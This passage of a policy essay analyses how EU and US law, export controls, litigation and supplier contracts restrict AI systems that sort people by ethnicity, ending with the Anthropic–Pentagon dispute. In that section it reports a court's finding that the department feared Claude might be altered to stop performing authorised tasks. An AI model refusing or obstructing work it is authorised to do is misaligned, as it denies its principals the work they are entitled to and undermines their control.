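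The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. Police forces may face smaller fines, or none, because each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public authorities.

### Five systems under the ban

The table gives the likely result for five systems that might be used to find northerners in the invented country, assuming it belongs to the EU.

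| System | Does Article 5(1)(g) prohibit it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that labels each passer-by's ethnicity | Almost certainly | It infers race from each face |
| Cameras that report only totals by district | Probably | They label each face in order to count |
| Filter on skin colour | Probably not | The Commission distinguishes skin colour from race |
| Score based on surnames | No | A surname is not biometric data |
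| Free-text search by clothing | No, if it responds only to clothing | Clothes are not biometric data |

The commander's camera is the easiest case because it meets all five conditions. Deleting each label a second later would not avoid the ban. A supplier's contract prohibiting ethnic alerts would not avoid it either, because the ban covers any misuse by the customer. The commander's lawyers would probably argue that "northerner" is not a race, or rely on the law enforcement exception. That exception fits a live alarm badly, because it is meant for datasets the police already hold, and the camera sorts people as they pass.

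Whether the ban covers systems that report only district totals is less clear. It does not apply to a system that categorises a whole group without looking at individuals, and St Petersburg's officials described their cameras as a statistical tool. But the Commission's guidelines list software that uses bodily features to count people by age, gender or ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation. Such software must classify each face before it can report a total of 800 northerners. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think-tank analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, contradicts the guidelines by listing the same example among group systems that escape the ban. A supplier might still argue that the total is the system's only outcome. An estimate from census tables would clearly be outside the ban, even if police used it to decide which district to patrol.

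The Commission's reading also creates a problem for the transport ministry that used the same camera to check whether officers stopped too many northerners. Even though the ministry was checking for unfair treatment, its software inferred race from each driver's face. The ministry could argue that it was labelling a lawfully acquired dataset. Asking people to label a sample of the video by hand would be safer, because the Act covers only AI systems.

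The skin colour filter is probably not banned, because the Commission says that a system sorting people by skin or eye colour is not prohibited, unlike one that claims to detect race from a voice. Doctors have good reasons to sort pictures by skin colour, for example when diagnosing cancer. But police who want to stop Black people can use a filter labelled "dark skin" instead of one labelled "Black". The ban depends on the system's objective, so it might apply if a tender or an email showed that the police bought the filter to find a racial group. Without such evidence, a supplier may be able to avoid the ban by relabelling a race filter as a skin colour filter.

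A surname score can reveal ethnicity as effectively as a face, but a surname is not biometric data, so the biometric ban does not cover the score. Another part of Article 5 might apply, because it prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police therefore could not use a crime score based only on surnames. They might still be allowed to use the score to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. This ban also does not cover predictions of administrative offences, so it would not stop a benefits office from scoring applicants on how likely they are to make mistakes.

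Searches by clothing fall outside the ban because the Commission excludes clothes and accessories. It gives scarves and crosses as examples, though they are among the most obvious signs of religion. But a search for clothing may also depend on faces, because a vision-language model compares the description with the whole picture. If a search for "traditional northern dress" also returns northerners in jeans, the software is partly sorting people by their faces. A regulator could test for this by running the search on pictures of northerners and other people in identical clothes.

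An operator who typed "northerner" into the same search box would probably break the ban. The supplier's position is less clear. The Commission expects suppliers of general-purpose systems to include reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. But it accepts that a supplier may be able to do little more than prohibit the use, give instructions, and act when it learns of a breach if the ban is tied to a particular purpose, as this one is.

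### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers several of these cases because it is not limited to biometric data. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and other sensitive traits, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has held that the ban also covers processing that allows such information to be revealed, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A landlord who uses an ordinary list of tenants' surnames to work out which tenants are northerners is therefore processing sensitive data. The same reasoning could apply to a private security firm that searches its video for headscarves.

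Article 9 of the GDPR is weaker than an outright ban because it has exceptions, including explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. The Future of Privacy Forum asks for guidance on systems that the GDPR would allow but the AI Act prohibits. Suppose a website offers to guess visitors' race from a selfie and obtains their explicit consent. That may satisfy Article 9, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The best reading is that the website must obey both laws, so it could not offer the service.

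Police investigating crime follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as race, ethnic origin or religious belief. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A police score based on surnames could therefore break the rule even without biometric data, and so could a skin colour filter that leads officers to stop mostly Black people.

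Article 11(3) bans profiling only if it results in discrimination, so somebody has to show that it did. Police will often reply that they had a good reason for treating people differently. The Dutch appeal court required very weighty reasons in the border police case, which would make that defence difficult, but the case concerned officers' own choices, not automated profiling. Data protection law also does not cover statistics that no longer relate to any individual, such as district totals, though police who act on them must still obey the general rules against discrimination.

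*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made it easier to use ethnic data to check AI systems for bias. The new Article 4a lets suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They can do so only if other data would not work, and they must restrict access, record their reasons and delete the data afterwards. They also cannot pass the data to anyone else, so a police force that wanted an outside statistics office to hold the ethnic labels would probably need a different legal basis.

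### Enforcement so far

For most of its first 18 months, the ban had little enforcement. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the enforcement rules start to apply. Member states were still choosing the responsible authorities when the Commission published the report in May. In March, the official list included contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban became enforceable in August 2025, but it had seen no enforcement action announced by early 2026.

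Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for prohibited AI in September 2026 (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing was among the industries it inspected. There is no public sign yet of a fine for inferring race or ethnicity. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, but a driver waved aside by an officer may never learn that software selected the car.

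The Commission's AI Office gained its own enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and fine the companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

The July amendments left Article 5(1)(g) unchanged but added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans cover a supplier whose system foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the system was not intended to produce it. Lawmakers could have written the same rule for video search tools that foreseeably sort people by race. For now, the expectation that suppliers prevent such sorting appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

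Systems that categorise people by sensitive traits but fall outside the ban count as "high-risk", so their suppliers will have duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until then, a supplier that finds a way round the ban also avoids them.

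### Equal protection and intent in the United States

The US Constitution requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts hold the federal government to much the same standard. If a government rule openly classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The commander's alert would face this test because it explicitly selects "northerners". A driver challenging it would not have to prove that the commander disliked northerners.

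Courts are much more lenient with a rule that does not mention race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose, not just an unequal effect. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, it said that officials must have chosen the policy at least partly because of its effect on the group, not merely in spite of it.

Suppose the commander replaces the ethnic alert with one for cars registered in two districts, and 90 per cent of the drivers stopped are northerners. An email saying "this will get us the northerners" would give the drivers a strong case. If the commander says instead that the two districts had the most smuggling arrests, the drivers will need other evidence of intent, such as a sudden departure from normal procedure. Intent is even harder to prove with a model trained on past arrests, because it may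 learn to select those districts without anyone having decided to target northerners. There may then be no intent to prove, unless officials kept the model because it selected northerners.

The Justice Department used to prohibit police forces that received its money from causing unjustified unequal effects, but it repealed those rules in December 2025. The equal protection guarantee does not bind private landlords or employers, but civil rights statutes do. Some of these statutes cover unequal effects as well as deliberate discrimination.

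### Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo

People stopped by agents can also rely on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An agent needs reasonable suspicion to detain someone briefly. In a 1975 case about patrols near the Mexican border, the Supreme Court held that looking Mexican did not by itself justify a stop but could be one relevant factor.

In July 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles temporarily barred immigration agents there from stopping people based solely on any combination of four factors. *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, published in a University of North Carolina law journal, lists them as apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a bus stop or car wash, and the type of work someone did.

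On 8 September 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* to suspend the restriction until the appeal and any further review by the Court had ended. The majority gave no reasons.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, wrote in a concurrence that the people suing were unlikely to have standing, the legal right to ask for an order against future stops, according to Dorf on Law's *Working While Brown is the New Driving While Black* (2025). He also thought the stops were probably lawful. He wrote that "apparent ethnicity alone cannot furnish reasonable suspicion", but that it could be a "relevant factor" alongside others.

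Kavanaugh relied partly on an estimate that about 2 million of the region's 20 million people were in the country unlawfully. Nearly half the region's residents, or about 9.4 million people, are Latino. Even if everyone there unlawfully were Latino, the share of Latinos there lawfully would be

1 − (2 ÷ 9.4) ≈ 0.79.

Selecting people by ethnicity would therefore pick the wrong person about four times in five. Considering the type of work and the place might improve those odds, but millions of citizens and lawful residents also speak Spanish, wait at bus stops and do manual work. Justice Sonia Sotomayor similarly argued in her dissent that the four factors described too many innocent people. She called the decision "unconscionably irreconcilable with our nation's constitutional guarantees", according to Democracy Docket's *In Latest Unsigned Order, SCOTUS Blesses Trump’s Use of Racial Profiling*.

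People who think the government should never consider race also criticized the concurrence. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argued that it contradicts the principle of a "color-blind" government. Using ethnicity as one factor in a stop may satisfy the Fourth Amendment under the 1975 decision, but it is hard to reconcile with strict scrutiny. An agency that put apparent ethnicity into a risk score could therefore cite the concurrence in its defense and still face equal protection claims from the people it stopped.

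The order let agents resume such stops, which critics began calling "Kavanaugh stops", but it did not establish that they are lawful. Kavanaugh wrote only for himself, and Border Criminologies' *Whose Common Sense?* (2025) points out that his concurrence sets no precedent. In December 2025, in a case about sending the National Guard to Illinois, Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that officers must not make immigration stops inside the country based on race or ethnicity. He did not explain there how this fits with treating ethnicity as a relevant factor.

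In March 2026, Judge Tostrud refused to prohibit the Minnesota stops for a reason much like Kavanaugh's point about standing. People seeking such an order must show that agents will soon detain them again, which favors an agency that stops many people once each. Thousands of people may have been stopped unlawfully without any of them being able to get a court to prevent the next stop.

### State laws

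Some American states have filled part of the gap, mostly by regulating private companies. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law does not apply to state or local government. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that it covers only data that can identify someone, so a shop camera that estimates ethnicity but stores no identifying template might not be covered.

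Another Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring. It also bans them from using zip codes as a proxy for race or other protected traits. Most laws instead leave challengers to prove that a piece of information stands in for ethnicity.

Texas has a narrower rule, in force since January 2026, that prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect alone does not prove intent, so the rule applies more easily to an alert set to "northerner" than to a model that has learned to select people from certain districts more often. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but its legislature postponed it before it took effect.

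California police may not rely "to any degree" on actual or perceived race or ethnicity in deciding whom to stop, unless they have a specific description of a suspect. This resembles CERD's broader definition of racial profiling, which has no exception for such descriptions. The California rule does not mention AI, but an officer who stops a driver because of an alert about the driver's ethnicity would break it. The rule does not apply to federal immigration agents.

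### National security and other exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, whoever runs it, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. An ordinary police force cannot claim it for crime-fighting or public security. A supplier that sells the same system to police and intelligence services must comply with the Act, but the intelligence services may still use the system for national security.

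The boundary between national security and policing is hard to enforce in terrorism cases, because the Court of Justice includes preventing terrorism in national security, but preventing terrorist crimes is also part of ordinary police work. If the invented country moved its checkpoint camera from the police to its intelligence service and said it was looking for northern terrorists, the AI Act might no longer apply. The Court has held that governments cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, but a driver would have to discover the system before challenging that claim in court. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would still prohibit discrimination.

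The US Constitution has no such exemption, but judges often defer to the government on security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test and upheld restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, even though the challengers cited the president's statements about Muslims. A security agency that selects people by nationality or travel history may get the same deference, even if nearly everyone it selects belongs to one ethnic group.

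The AI Act also has smaller exemptions. It does not cover research on a system before anyone sells it or puts it into service, so Article 5(1)(g) would not have stopped the Dalian study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. The ban applies only to the EU market and to use within the EU, which leaves sales abroad mainly to export law. The Act's duties for users do not apply to purely personal activities. The ban might not apply to a homeowner who asks a doorbell camera for an alert whenever a Black man walks past, though the company that supplied the camera would still have to obey it.

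## Controls on the companies that supply the systems

The EU's AI Act prevents a supplier from selling police in Europe a camera that infers race, but not from exporting the same camera to police elsewhere. Even if the buyer's government does not want to restrain itself, export controls can block that sale, a lawsuit can make the supplier pay for its consequences, and a contract can limit how the buyer uses the camera.

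### How the US Entity List works

The Entity List names foreign companies, public bodies and people who need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A committee drawn from several US government departments can add a company only if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a company that deletes an ethnicity function may still remain on the list.

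In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), 20 were police bodies, including the bureau in Aksu, the prefecture from which the leaked list of detainees came. The other eight were companies that the US government accused of enabling the abuses. They included Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, all of which had offered or described ways to detect Uyghurs.

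Exporters now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules if one of these 28 entities is the buyer, the final user or an intermediary. By default, officials refuse a licence, except for a few items such as medical products that protect against chemical weapons. The rules also cover American goods resold from a third country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) therefore warned companies and universities outside the United States to be careful too.

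A listing mainly restricts what a company can buy. Dahua's listing did not forbid it to sell an existing Uyghur alert to police elsewhere in China. Listings also do little to restrict software that anyone can download, because US export rules generally do not cover published open-source code. A listed company can use CLIP, the model behind some video search tools, as freely as anyone else.

### What the 2019 listing changed

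Wilbur Ross, then US commerce secretary, said the blacklisting of 28 Chinese entities would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (Radio Free Asia, *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*). The evidence for such a large effect is weak. As one early result, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime (WorldECR, 2019).

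The listing did not quickly lead companies to remove ethnic functions from their products. The Dahua documents that mention Uyghur warnings and tracking date from two and five months after the listing. Hikvision said it had cancelled its minority recognition feature, but journalists had already exposed the feature, so it is impossible to tell how much the listing contributed.

Hikvision's annual revenue also rose, from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. The company might have grown faster without the listing, and other American restrictions also affected it during those years. But a company that sells mostly to Chinese customers can survive losing some American suppliers.

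In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, this time explicitly because the company had developed software that could identify Uyghurs. The measure delayed SenseTime's share sale in Hong Kong by about two weeks, but the company found other investors and raised more than $700 million before the end of the month.

Another gap was that listing a company did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the extension that November under a trade truce with China, and the suspension was due to last until November 2026.

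### European export rules and an American proposal

The EU's 2021 export rules, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, list products that always need a licence, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls, but face recognition is not among them. Article 5 also covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", products specially designed for watching people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for such a product if a national authority warns that the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter learns this from its own checks, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

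If a European company receives a tender from the invented country for cameras that label drivers "northerner" or "other", it knows enough to have to report the sale, provided the cameras count as cyber-surveillance items. If the tender asks only for "person attributes" and the commander adds the northern label after delivery, the company may have nothing to report. A company that asks its customers few questions is also less likely to learn anything it would have to report.

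It is uncertain whether the cameras would fall under Article 5. According to guidelines that the European Commission issued in October 2024, face recognition used to analyse stored video can fall under it, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. A supplier will argue that the camera is not covert because it stands on a bridge in plain view. The best answer is that drivers cannot see that the camera is sorting them by ethnicity.

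The United States proposed a more specific rule in July 2024. It would have required licences to export face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but not those that only unlock a phone or a door. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without completing the rule, and no final version seems to have followed. American controls therefore still depend mostly on who the customer is, and they work poorly against a police force that the government has not yet listed.

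### Doe v. Cisco

Export controls apply before a sale, but the prospect of being sued for damages afterwards might also make a supplier more careful. *Doe v. Cisco* tested whether American courts would allow such a lawsuit.

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, sued the American network equipment maker Cisco in 2011. Falun Gong is not an ethnic group, but the case, like a Uyghur alarm, raised the question of whether a company is liable if it adapts a surveillance system to find a persecuted group. The plaintiffs said that Cisco had developed customised software at its California offices for China's "Golden Shield" surveillance network. They said the authorities had used it to identify, arrest and torture thousands of believers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026).

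Cisco's own documents give some support to the plaintiffs' claim. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify more than 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. In other presentations, Cisco called such material a "threat". The presentations are evidence of what Cisco told potential customers, but they do not prove that police used a Cisco product to find any particular plaintiff.

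Cisco has long maintained that it sold China the same standard equipment it sold everyone else. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly group that supported Cisco in court, also says the company lawfully sold networking hardware and software. Before the Supreme Court, Cisco argued that the Alien Tort Statute, an 18th-century law that lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law, never allows claims for aiding and abetting. This argument did not depend on what Cisco had sold. Law360 (2026) reported that several justices seemed sceptical at the hearing in April 2026.

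Cisco nevertheless won by 6 votes to 3 on 23 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the Court barred judges from creating any new kind of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, not just claims for aiding and abetting. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which one plaintiff had used to sue two Cisco executives, does not cover people who only help a torturer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett acknowledged in the majority opinion that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts", but concluded that courts should not create a remedy.

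After 15 years, no court had decided whether Cisco had customised its products. A trial could have forced the company to produce contracts, designs and emails. Such documents are often the only way to learn whether a supplier sold a general tool or built one to find a particular group.

The ruling has largely removed the risk of this type of lawsuit for American suppliers, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*. Congress could restore that risk by letting victims sue companies for knowingly aiding human rights abuses. Unless it does, a Uyghur whom police detained because of an alert from an American-made system would need to find a claim under state law or in another country's courts.

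### Contract terms and checks before a sale

A supplier can also restrict a customer by contract. A useful contract would forbid the customer from creating any label, alert or search for an ethnic group, whether directly or through a proxy. It would also require an audit log that someone outside the customer's organisation can read, and let the supplier end support if the customer breaks the rule. A ban on "misuse" would be too vague, because a commander who stops northerners for their ethnicity may not consider that misuse.

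The strength of that last threat depends on where the software runs. A supplier that provides video search from its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. If the software runs on a police force's own machines, the supplier can usually only withhold updates and repairs, and the existing alarm may work for years without either.

A check before a sale is more valuable than the power to punish afterwards. CERD advises companies not to sell where the risk of discrimination is too high. To apply that advice, a supplier has to read the tender, look at the buyer's record and ask what other equipment the system will connect to. Someone other than the sales manager should be able to stop the sale.

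Buyers can impose terms too. A city buying ordinary security cameras can refuse any product with an ethnicity field, require the supplier to ask before adding new attributes, and reserve the right to inspect the settings. If large buyers rejected products with an ethnicity function, suppliers like Tevian, which called the function a "check mark" for many clients, would have a commercial reason to remove it.

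Some licences for open-weight models prohibit discrimination or military use, but the developer cannot see who runs a copy, so it seldom learns of a breach. In 2024, Chinese researchers with links to the army described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta could object, but it could not take the model back. Such licences mainly influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

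### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 a state customer publicly rejected a supplier's terms. The dispute is the best recent evidence of what happens when a supplier insists on a limit, although it did not concern ethnic selection.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Their contracts allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these prohibitions as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the defence department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

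In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The department objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to get an exception. Officials also said that arguing over individual uses with a supplier was unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). These objections had some merit, because commanders cannot wait for a company's lawyers during an attack and voters cannot remove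 a chief executive the way they can remove a government.

But permission for all lawful uses protects people only as far as the law does. In a country whose laws let police stop people for being northerners, the phrase would permit the commander's red light. Even in the United States, courts have not settled how far immigration agents may consider ethnicity, so a supplier that accepted the phrase could not be sure which uses it had permitted.

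On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. When it refused, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, one of which Congress had passed to protect military systems from sabotage.

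On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and that it had continued negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority found that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks.

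The second ruling allowed the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller supplier might not have survived such a loss. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to forbid ethnic analytics in an American defence contract risks losing defence work from other companies as well as the contract itself.

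### When the buyer goes elsewhere

The main objection to all these measures is that a determined buyer will find another supplier, and the Anthropic case largely supports it. In February, the department already had three rival models on its unclassified systems, and their makers had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the department. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael said he wanted several suppliers on "the same exact terms". According to Martin (2026) in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, the department signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks on 1 May, nine weeks after Hegseth's deadline.

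Replacing Claude took longer than signing contracts. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reported that one official had conceded beforehand that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. Staff stood to lose software agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement (Air Force Times, 2026). In September the Defense Department still expected moving its classified work to take until October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 6 October the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Claude after missing its end-of-August target.

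One of the world's richest customers, with several willing suppliers, needed about seven months to replace a model like Claude. A poorer government might need longer. But an ethnic classifier is far simpler, and a police force that already has labelled photographs could probably replace one in weeks.

The value of a delay depends on when it begins. On the invented bridge, the improved classifier leads officers to search 95 northerners a day for being northerners. If every capable supplier refuses before the system is installed and the commander needs 210 days to build one, the refusals prevent up to

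95 × 210 = 19,950 searches,

though officers would still pick out some of those drivers by sight. If a supplier withdraws after installation, the commander can run the old software until the new one is ready, and the withdrawal may prevent none. The Defense Department likewise kept using Claude while it arranged replacements.

Refusals also have to be nearly unanimous, because the buyer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each capable company has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 64 per cent with two companies and about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) with ten. An export rule that binds every company in a country makes refusal by all of them more likely, but it does not bind competitors abroad.

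Controls on suppliers work best in a market with few of them, and ethnic classification has many. Chinese police can buy it from domestic companies, St Petersburg bought it from a Russian contractor, and anyone can download an open-weight model that infers ethnicity accurately enough for a persecutor to use. Far fewer companies make advanced chips, but a government that denied them to a city's camera network would also deny them to the city's hospitals, and a classifier for a single ethnic group can run on older chips.

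Suppliers have the most influence over customers who do not particularly want to select people by ethnicity. AxxonSoft disabled its ethnicity attributes after journalists asked about them, without facing a sanction or a lawsuit, and its ordinary customers had little reason to look for a replacement.
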